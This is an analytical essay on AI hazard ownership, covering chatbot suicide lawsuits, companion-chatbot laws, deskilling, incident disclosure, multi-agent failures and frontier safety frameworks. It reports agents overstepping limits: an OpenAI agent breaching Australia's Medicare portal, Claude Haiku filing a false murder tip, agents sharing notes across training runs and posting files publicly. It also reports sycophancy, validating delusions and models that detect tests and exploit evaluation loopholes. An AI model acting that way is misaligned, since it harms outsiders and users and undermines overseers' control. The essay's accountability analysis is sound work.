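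The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and have produced the logs of his conversations. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated cases by December. Some plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves. In IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), two people say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The families were still pursuing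 their claims on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT fostered dependence in young users, as Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată* reports. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that eight more states followed on 14 October, and that Texas reportedly sued later that month. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the eight states mainly argue that OpenAI deceived the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe. This argument may avoid some of the difficulty of proving causation, because it focuses on what the company told people as well as on what happened to any one user.

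The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o helped her come off her medicine without a doctor's approval and praised her for refusing a blood test. Their lawyers note that OpenAI's Model Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule that users cannot override, while its guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority. OpenAI calls the case heartbreaking and points out that it has withdrawn the model. No court has tested the claims, but the difference between the two rules fits the idea that companies respond to legal exposure, since newspapers had sued OpenAI over copyright before any bereaved family sued it over a death.

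Lawsuits hold a company accountable for failure, which is one part of ownership, but they do not always give a hazard a lasting owner. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, faced a wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old boy and then several others. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming serious legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. According to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, forty state attorneys general intervened that month to insist that any sale address the safety and privacy problems.

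By late November, 42 of them were trying to stop the sale of the platform and the private chats of more than 21 million users. UNIAN's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів* reports that the only known bidder was a firm registered the day before the company chose its main buyer, and that this bidder could ignore requests to delete conversations. Meanwhile, Disney had hired the chief executive and offered jobs to almost 70 former employees. The people who knew how the product worked could therefore end up at a different company from the one that held its users' chats.

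### OpenAI's work with clinicians

In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors had helped it improve ChatGPT. They wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, rated the model's responses and advised on policy. The table gives the main results from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A bad response is one that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

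| Subject | Share of weekly users showing possible signs | Fall in bad responses in everyday use | Fall in bad responses to hard cases, judged by clinicians | Good responses in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

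The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two comparisons used an earlier version of GPT-5, so the columns measure slightly different improvements. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also wrote the standard for a good answer. Better answers may not leave users better off, since a lonely person could regularly get excellent replies about the value of human friendship and still spend every night with the chatbot.

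By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share of users showing possible signs of emotional reliance was still 0.15%, that was about 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Sycophancy had lacked such a test in April. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what emotional reliance score would stop a launch. The company had introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in February 2026 it was preparing a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user might need support.

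It is less clear who at OpenAI is responsible for chatbots' effects on users' minds and skills. In December 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that he was hiring a Head of Preparedness and named mental health among the challenges. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for mental health. Suicides meet the framework's criterion that a harm be irremediable, but separate deaths are unlikely to reach its threshold of thousands. When OpenAI listed its research leaders and their subjects in August 2026, mental health was not among them. The new post may have given mental health an influential advocate, but no rule came with it that would let its holder delay a launch.

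### Laws for companion chatbots

Legislators moved faster on chatbots than on most AI hazards, and they often talked about particular children. In a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), another member of the California Assembly called Adam Raine's death "not an edge case" but a warning. California already required operators of companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user, to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content. In September 2026 the governor signed a much stricter law, called Adam's Law.

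National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes a state law that limits a child's use of a companion chatbot to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or flattering the child excessively. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue over violations of some of the duties. Most of the duties start in July 2027.

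Operators must also undergo an independent child-safety audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. California is the first state to require one, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Auditors can now examine a company's measures against emotional reliance because the law requires the company to have them.

New York's law, signed in October, takes effect in January 2027. A chatbot may not tell a child that it has feelings, pose as a friend or partner, or encourage secrecy, and the attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. The law also restricts flattery. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warns that some terms are vague and that it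 is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and banned behaviour begins. In California, business groups had complained that a bill's duties were too prescriptive and would cost start-ups disproportionately, according to a bill analysis for the state Assembly.

Both laws mainly protect children. Adults benefit indirectly, because a New York company must apply the rules to anyone it has not confirmed to be an adult, and a Californian operator that does not check ages must protect everyone as it would a child. Adults who prove their age get few of these protections, even though some adults say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

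No US federal agency has taken charge of these effects. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess companion chatbots' effects on children. Such orders gather information but don't require companies to change their products. A year later the FTC confirmed a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which will probably focus on AI systems that escape their developers' control, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported on 1 October that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

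### Do chatbots cause the harm?

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that, if the tragedy has a cause at all, his "misuse" or unauthorised use of ChatGPT contributed to it. In a gentler, more general reply in the February 2026 update, OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because the first court filings often leave out many of the circumstances, and stresses how many people ChatGPT helps.

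People in despair confide in whatever is available, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some who die by suicide even if it never makes anything worse. Suppose a chatbot talks 50 people a year out of suicide and pushes 10 others towards it. It saves lives on balance, but the 10 families have transcripts to show a court, and hardly anyone hears about the 50. But if the company can prevent the 10 deaths without losing the 50 rescues, it should do so, and the net benefit does not excuse leaving a known fault in place.

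The research partly supports both sides. In one study that Chalkidis and Søgaard summarise, users of AI friendship apps said the apps made them feel less lonely. The same researchers then surveyed almost 600 American users and found that a stronger relationship with the AI was associated with greater well-being, while loneliness and fear of other people's judgement were associated with addiction. A person can evidently gain comfort from a chatbot while becoming dependent on it. In another team's tests of how chatbots respond to people with mental health problems, the chatbots sometimes encouraged delusions and failed to recognise a crisis.

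That result shows that chatbots can behave dangerously, but not how often someone comes to harm. In the MIT study, heavy users were lonelier, but lonely people may be more inclined to use a chatbot heavily. There are still no good figures for how common AI addiction is, and doctors have no formal diagnosis for it. According to an analysis for the California Senate, written in connection with the new child-safety bills, the full effects of turning to AI instead of people are unknown.

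Developers are right that nobody has established chatbots' net effect on users' minds and skills. But that is a weaker reason for inaction than it sounds, because OpenAI turned on biological safeguards without definitive evidence. The evidence that models sometimes validate delusions is more direct than the evidence OpenAI had then.

### Why loss of skill still has no owner

Self-harm linked to chatbots became the responsibility of particular organisations because there were identifiable victims, parents who could sue and transcripts that could be used in court. Deskilling has none of these, and a person who has become slightly worse at writing may not notice.

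The eight states' lawsuits come closest to a legal claim about these effects. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints include harm to critical thinking, but in a long list that also includes bad tax advice. The cases are mostly about violence, suicide and the safety of children. Adam's Law exempts certain educational and workplace chatbots. That makes sense for a law about companionship, but people are most likely to lose a skill, or never acquire it, at school or in the office.

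Evidence suggests but doesn't prove that AI assistance can weaken people's skills or hinder their learning. Doctors used to AI assistance during colonoscopies did substantially worse without it, though the study was observational, so something else may have changed. In a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, those with an AI assistant did better at unfamiliar data-science tasks. Afterwards, they were less able to answer technical questions about the new skills and recognise the AI's limitations, and they had more confidence in it. In a smaller study, 52 novice programmers learned to use something new. Those with AI help understood less and were worse at finding errors, and they didn't work significantly faster.

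The consultants and programmers, however, had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, and the two problems have different remedies. Most of the evidence on the loss of existing skills comes from one-time surveys in which people rate their own thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that such surveys cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other differences between heavy users and other people.

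Some philosophers would also dispute that this is a harm. Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" view is that a reliable tool becomes part of how a person thinks. Adults who use a calculator miss little of the skill they lose. How much such a loss matters depends largely on whether a person will need to work without the AI or notice when it is wrong. The consultants' overconfidence is worrying because they would be poor judges of the AI's work.

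Developers could try to reduce these effects. Chalkidis and Søgaard gave the model DeepSeek V3.2 a short instruction to protect the user's abilities and to ask questions instead of giving long answers. When asked for a recipe, the model normally gave one in full, but with the instruction it first asked questions about the request. Nobody has tested whether this preserves any skill, and users might well switch to a rival that just supplies the recipe. Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest compulsory time limits. These would be technically easy, since companies already cut off users of free plans who exceed their allowance, but limits meant to protect users would cost the company revenue.

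Employers are better candidates to own the hazard for some skills. A hospital is responsible for its patients, keeps records of what its doctors find, and could have them perform a share of colonoscopies without AI. It could therefore own the hazard for that skill without the developer's help. A school could do something similar for essay writing.

By mid-2025, about 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work, according to a study by OpenAI and outside economists. Someone who stops writing his own personal letters has no employer to make him practise, and he may reasonably consider that his own business. Adults are entitled to let a skill go, but they can make an informed choice only if someone has studied what people tend to lose, and no single developer has much reason to fund that research.

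## Who is responsible when AI agents harm outsiders or each other?

An AI agent can harm people who, unlike chatbot users, did not choose to use the product and may never have heard of it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, highlighted a small example reported by ABC News. A user's AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo that.

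The developer trained the model, the user set the task, the gym owned the system and the other customer lost a place. None of them was likely to see the whole event. The user saw a successful booking, while the other customer saw at most that their place on the list was gone. The developer may have had a record of the agent's steps, but no particular reason to look at it.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the ordinary way of finding fault fails with agents, because it assumes that humans make decisions one after another and that an injury can be clearly traced to its cause. With agents, nobody controls every step, the actions happen too fast for people to intervene, and few legal or ethical rules fit. They conclude that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's", which is the problem of many hands again. But they also warn that calling a system "autonomous"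 draws attention away from the people who chose its permissions and task. That warning fits two incidents from the summer of 2026 better than their conclusion does, because in each a single company had both trained the model and set the task.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in an internal test gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company said in a statement, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, "Our models took actions we did not intend." OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

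Apparently nobody knew about the breach for almost eight weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems missed it and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later asked investigators to find out why. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The company was by then reviewing its models' past behaviour because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

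OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public address where researchers report security flaws. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate five days later, and Albanese learned of it the following weekend. Officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

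Albanese objected to the form of the notice as well as the delay. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had even met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email. Altman may not have known about the breach by then. In OpenAI's defence, the address was meant for outsiders to report weaknesses, and Australia seems to have had no procedure for a company whose own agent had broken in.

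OpenAI could act on this hazard, and its own review found the breach. But it started that review only after a different victim had gone public, and it isn't expected to face any consequences in Australia, where taxpayers are paying for the forensic investigation. Services Australia was also partly responsible, because the portal was an outdated system, which the government has since closed. Agencies have reason to replace old websites, but the portal's age hardly excuses OpenAI, whose agent got in.

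### The Philadelphia tip

Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Its message falsely claimed that the writer had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic instructed the model never to log in, make purchases or submit "anything destructive", but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

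The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. A detective who believed it might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned an innocent person. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September. It stopped the automated test and added a check for future ones, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October and met them the next day. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks.

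Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this and similar cases, all of which the company says had minimal real-world impact. The company had already notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked that its safeguards and monitoring worked. The police still called the delay "unacceptable".

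| Step | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 June | 18 July |
| The developer finds out | 11 August, after 54 days | 28 September, after 72 days |
| The developer tells the organisation affected | 10 September, 30 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |
| Total delay | 84 days | 81 days |
| The public learns of it | 24 September | 9 October |

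In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew anything had happened. If a law had required each developer to notify the victim within three days of discovery, the Australian government would still have waited 57 days and the Philadelphia police 75. A duty to report therefore achieves little unless developers must also search their records for incidents. On its own, it could even discourage them from searching, since they would only have to report what they discovered.

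### Did any law require the companies to report?

In July, OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. Harmonious Discourse's *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay written in August, claims that no law obliged either company to tell anyone.

California's law on frontier AI was the obvious one to apply to the July incidents, but it mostly covers deaths, injuries and very large losses, and the incidents caused nothing on that scale. The law also covers a model that deliberately evades its developer's controls. The essay argues that this provision did not apply to the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards for the test. A lawyer might dispute that, since the sealed test environment was also a control and OpenAI had not switched it off.

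The claim is easier to defend for the Medicare breach. The agent got round the Australian government's controls, so a rule about evading the developer's controls would not obviously apply. OpenAI and Anthropic also told Australia's parliament in October that they could choose whether to report such incidents and would welcome a duty to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

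Older data breach laws do not fill the gap very well, because they generally require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, and it must notice the breach first. According to the essay, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed. The earliest of the disclosed incidents dated from April, but Anthropic began searching its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in.

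So the claim seems right for the Medicare breach, probably right for the Philadelphia tip and arguable for Hugging Face. It concerns only the duty to report, not whether the Medicare access was itself a crime, which nobody has settled. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

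Governments have started to respond. On 9 October, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, which mentions no statute or penalty behind the requirement. In Australia, a government review recommended that ministers "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers have since announced a regulator that could penalise companies for slow notification. Companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which should make them less afraid of searching their own records.

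When reporting is optional, it is hard to know why a company has disclosed nothing. By early August, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed no comparable failures, according to *The Courtesy Regime*. They may have had none, not looked for any, or decided not to disclose them. The two companies that did disclose failures got bad press for it, which gave others a reason to keep quiet. The essay also takes seriously the suspicion that the disclosures were advertising, since a model that can break into a well-defended company must be very capable. If so, the public would hear more about impressive failures than about embarrassing ones.

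The main practical objection to compulsory reporting is that there would be too many reports. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, according to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. In some, testers were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and most of the cases are not known to have caused real-world harm. A regulator that received them all would have trouble finding the serious ones. A narrower rule would require a company to notify the owner of any outside system on which its agent had acted without permission. This would cover the portal and the police website but not an agent that misbehaves inside a sealed test.

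### Failures that belong to no single agent

OpenAI could have prevented the Medicare breach, and Anthropic the false tip, without anybody else's help. Other failures arise only when agents meet. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, Hammond and colleagues divide them into three kinds according to what the agents are trying to achieve:

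- Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but get in each other's way, for example when two delivery robots each wait for the other to leave a lift.
- Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could have agreed on, as in a bidding war that ruins both bidders.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people need them to compete or to check one another, for example when rival shops' pricing agents both keep prices high.

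Hammond and colleagues treat cascading errors as an effect of the network connecting the agents, which can make any of the three failures more likely or more damaging.

The clearest recent observations come from OpenAI, which disclosed in September that models in separate training runs had used one of its internal systems to leave notes, which other agents read and used to improve their answers. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI was concerned that this could give an agent more computing power than intended. It could also undermine the assumption that training and test examples are independent. In another case, agents preparing a spreadsheet together could not open each other's files, so they put the spreadsheet on a public website.

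OpenAI blamed the spreadsheet incident on a faulty file setup, which it repaired. It later turned off live internet access during training. These decisions were fairly easy because OpenAI owned every agent and the system that connected them. If the agents had belonged to three companies, each would have needed the others' records just to find out what had happened.

Developers test some of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists a test of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The test is useful against an agent that tries to recruit others, but it only examines how one agent responds to one kind of request. A group of agents can also do harm when every request is authorised. When the agents belong to different firms, this harm is hard to see because each firm normally records only its own side of the interaction. This may partly explain why there is so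 little evidence of such harm and why so few companies mention the risk.

### Three agents that pass their tests and fail together

Suppose ten hospitals each use 100 boxes of a drug a week, and one wholesaler receives 1,000 boxes a week to supply them. Three agents are involved, each from a different maker.

| Agent | Rule | Test it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Buying agent, used by five of the hospitals | Order 50% extra while a shortage warning is in force | Its hospital does not run out in a real shortage |
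| The wholesaler's stock agent | When orders exceed stock, fill the same share of every order | It favours no customer |
| A warning service's agent | Warn of a shortage whenever the wholesaler fills less than 90% of orders | It would have caught every past shortage |

One week a lorry breaks down and only 850 boxes arrive. The stock agent fills 85% of each order, and the warning service's agent correctly issues a warning.

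The next week 1,000 boxes arrive, exactly what the hospitals need. But the five hospitals with buying agents now order 150 boxes each, and the other five order 100 each, which makes 1,250. The stock agent can fill only 80% of that, which is below 90%, so the warning stays in force and the buying agents keep ordering extra. From then on, the hospitals with buying agents receive 120 boxes a week and the others receive 80.

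The half of the hospitals that never used a buying agent are now a fifth short of a drug that is not scarce, while the other half are stockpiling it. Nothing in the rules will end the shortage, however long it lasts.

Changing any one of the rules could stop it. For instance, the warning service could compare deliveries with what hospitals use, or the buying agent could stop ordering extra once its hospital's shelves are full. With hindsight, an investigator could blame any of the three makers, but each could reply that its rule was sensible and that it had tested the rule properly.

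None of the makers could easily have tested the combination. The buying agent's maker could have simulated a wholesaler, but would have had to guess the other two rules. The wholesaler sees every order but not the reason for it, and the warning service sees only how much of each order the wholesaler fills. The hospitals going short know only that their deliveries have fallen, and a shortage warning seems to explain why.

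A health regulator with the right powers could ask each of the three makers for a copy of its agent and run the copies together. Testing this way gets harder as the market grows. With ten buying agents, five stock agents and four warning services, there are 200 combinations, and an update to one buying agent changes 20 of them. The regulator could test the most common combinations, but it could not keep up with all of them.

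Monitoring would be cheaper. The wholesaler could set an alarm for weeks when supply is normal but orders are far above normal, and have a person phone a few hospitals when it goes off. A duty to report incidents would not help much here, because every agent did what its maker intended and no maker would have an incident to report.

### Who could own these hazards?

The case for holding the developer responsible is strongest when it is testing or using its own agents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, compares the Hugging Face break-in to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers. Nobody would expect those people to have prepared for it. A developer can also correct a model's behaviour for all its customers at once. Australia's review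 favours holding developers responsible. It suggests making it a criminal offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes.

But a developer does not always have the records. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed models taking actions it had not approved during an evaluation with internet access. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that Anthropic had to ask the institute for details before it could investigate. A developer whose customers download a model and run it on their own computers may never see what the model does.

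Responsibility is even harder to assign when contractors are involved. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. It seems fair for Anthropic to answer to the organisations its models entered, and settle the matter with its partner afterwards. Those organisations had no dealings with the partner and could not be expected to work out which of the two made the mistake.

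The deployer decides what the agent is for and what it is allowed to access. Anthropic made its mistake in Philadelphia as a deployer, since one more line in the instructions would have ruled out sending forms. Any business that gives an agent its payment details can also set a spending limit. The case for holding deployers responsible is weaker when they are ordinary consumers, who cannot inspect an agent and may not know what it can do. Deployers also benefit from a persistent agent, while some of the harm falls on outsiders, such as the customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

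When harm comes from the interaction between agents, the best candidate for responsibility is the platform, meaning the operator of the place where they meet. The wholesaler is a small platform. It sees all the orders and can limit or suspend a customer without anyone else's permission. But many organisations become platforms without wanting to. Services Australia published statistics for researchers, and requiring it to withstand every company's agents would make it pay for defects in other people's products, whereas the wholesaler at least has contracts with its customers.

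A regulator for the industry could demand records from every company involved, and its rules would bind competitors equally. Of the multi-agent failures, price collusion probably comes closest to having an owner, because most countries have a competition authority. But competition law usually requires an agreement between companies, and two pricing agents may arrive at the same high price without one. In the hospital example, a health regulator might have power over the wholesaler but not over a company that publishes warnings. Distance is also a problem. Australian officials depended on a company across the Pacific to explain what its agent had done.

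A reasonable default would be that whoever runs an agent is held responsible first for the harm it does to others, and can then recover the cost from a developer or contractor that was at fault. If the user is a consumer, the company that supplied the agent should be responsible instead. The Philadelphia police and the gym's other customer would then both know whom to contact, if someone told them an agent was involved.

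This default does not work for the hospitals. No agent broke a rule, and the hospitals that went short could not have known that agents were the cause. The wholesaler is the obvious owner of this hazard because it can see the pattern and stop it. But it sells 1,000 boxes a week whether or not the loop continues, so someone would have to require it to look.

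## What do ownership gaps do to safety practice?

Safety work on an AI hazard usually follows these steps in order: finding the hazard, testing for it, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing the rest, then monitoring the system and learning from what goes wrong. The drug wholesaler would fail at the first step. The best public evidence about these steps at AI developers comes from their frontier safety frameworks.

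*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. On each criterion, a company got 0% if its framework did not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

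Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without developing new practices.

The benchmark was deliberately demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, despite having promised to share its results. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they scored.

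### Finding hazards

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 said their testers might come across new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones, but no company described how it would search for them. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had included a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

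OpenAI was apparently among the nine, which seems a little harsh, since in its 2025 framework it still promises to review its tracked categories periodically and says it takes advice from outside researchers where appropriate. But reviewing a list periodically is a weaker commitment than having a team whose job is to add to it.

Many unowned hazards are already known. Researchers have written about deskilling, the loss of skills, for years, but it is missing from the frameworks because no process adds it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a search for new risks could start with a simple literature review, which would have found deskilling quickly and with almost no effort.

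Most of the companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, usually some combination of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Few explain their omissions. Cohere does. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves because it considers the studies of how likely these are too immature. Monitoring these hazards then depends on other people's research, and the companies with the best access to the models have no duty to do that research.

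This year's *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international survey of AI risks, covers only those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The narrower report is meant to complement the work of other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. This is a sensible division of labour if those bodies cover the risks it leaves out.

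Someone also has to improve the methods for finding hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management and identifies who is best placed to work on them among developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators.

Anticipating misuse is one unsolved problem. What a general-purpose model can do depends on the instructions people give it and the tools and systems they connect it to. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for predicting misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

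An ownership gap could persist because no group has everything it needs to take the lead. Developers don't know which tools customers will attach to their models, and customers usually can't examine the models. A standards body could write a common method for both, but it would first want researchers to agree on one, and researchers need information from developers and customers to find out what works.

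Model cards, which record what an AI system is for, have existed since 2019, but companies use them unevenly. A developer could publish a good card, its customers could refuse to buy without one, or a regulator could require one. Each can reasonably wait for the others to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

Naming an owner would probably help more with model cards than with predicting misuse, because an owner can enforce a known practice straight away but may need years to develop a new one. Ziosi and colleagues similarly distinguish problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where organisations fail to apply what is already agreed. They identify a third kind, in which new AI safety practices conflict with established risk management. They deliberately propose no solutions. No organisation is obliged to solve a problem just because it is best placed to do so.

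### Testing

Developers test for the hazards on their lists before a release, and may not test for others until something goes wrong, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI.

Testing for listed hazards is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Developers may plausibly respond by spending more time on the same few hazards and less on the rest, though nothing in the frameworks confirms this.

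Outsiders check little of this work. No company in the assessment scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its test methods, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since improved on this by letting a formal outside reviewer of the company's risk reports publish anything except confidential information. The company must commission such a review only when a model could automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. METR's October review was still subject to Anthropic's veto.

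The formal reviewer must first judge whether the report has enough information to assess "the identified risks". Anthropic must also explain how it chose the catastrophic risks it assesses. A determined reviewer could therefore question that choice, but nobody is specifically assigned to look for risks that are missing.

### Setting limits

A useful limit on risk specifies how bad a harm would be and how likely it may become before the company has to act. None of the twelve frameworks specifies both. OpenAI sets a severity threshold, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the company does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. One executive could read the framework as allowing a 1% chance of harm that severe and another could read it as allowing one in a million, and an outsider could not tell which of them was wrong.

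Even if every company had a precise limit, nobody would have set one for the total. Each framework governs one company's models. Suppose twelve developers each keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their own models to one in a thousand. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one catastrophe happens in a given year is:

1 − 0.999^12 ≈ 1.2%

If twelve developers each keep to a limit of a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident per year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident over ten years is 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11%. To keep the total risk at one in a thousand a year, each developer would have to aim for about one in 12,000, and lower still whenever a new developer joined them.

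Different developers' risks are unlikely to be independent, since developers use similar training methods and could share the same flaw. That would make it somewhat less likely that anything goes wrong in a given year, but more likely that several things go wrong at once. Adding up each company's risk also leaves out failures that arise between different companies' agents, because no company's total includes them.

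Deliberate misuse works differently, because an attacker can choose the model. If eleven developers refuse to help with a weapon and the twelfth helps, the attacker gets the help. Better filters at the other eleven would not stop that attacker, so the overall risk depends heavily on the least careful developer.

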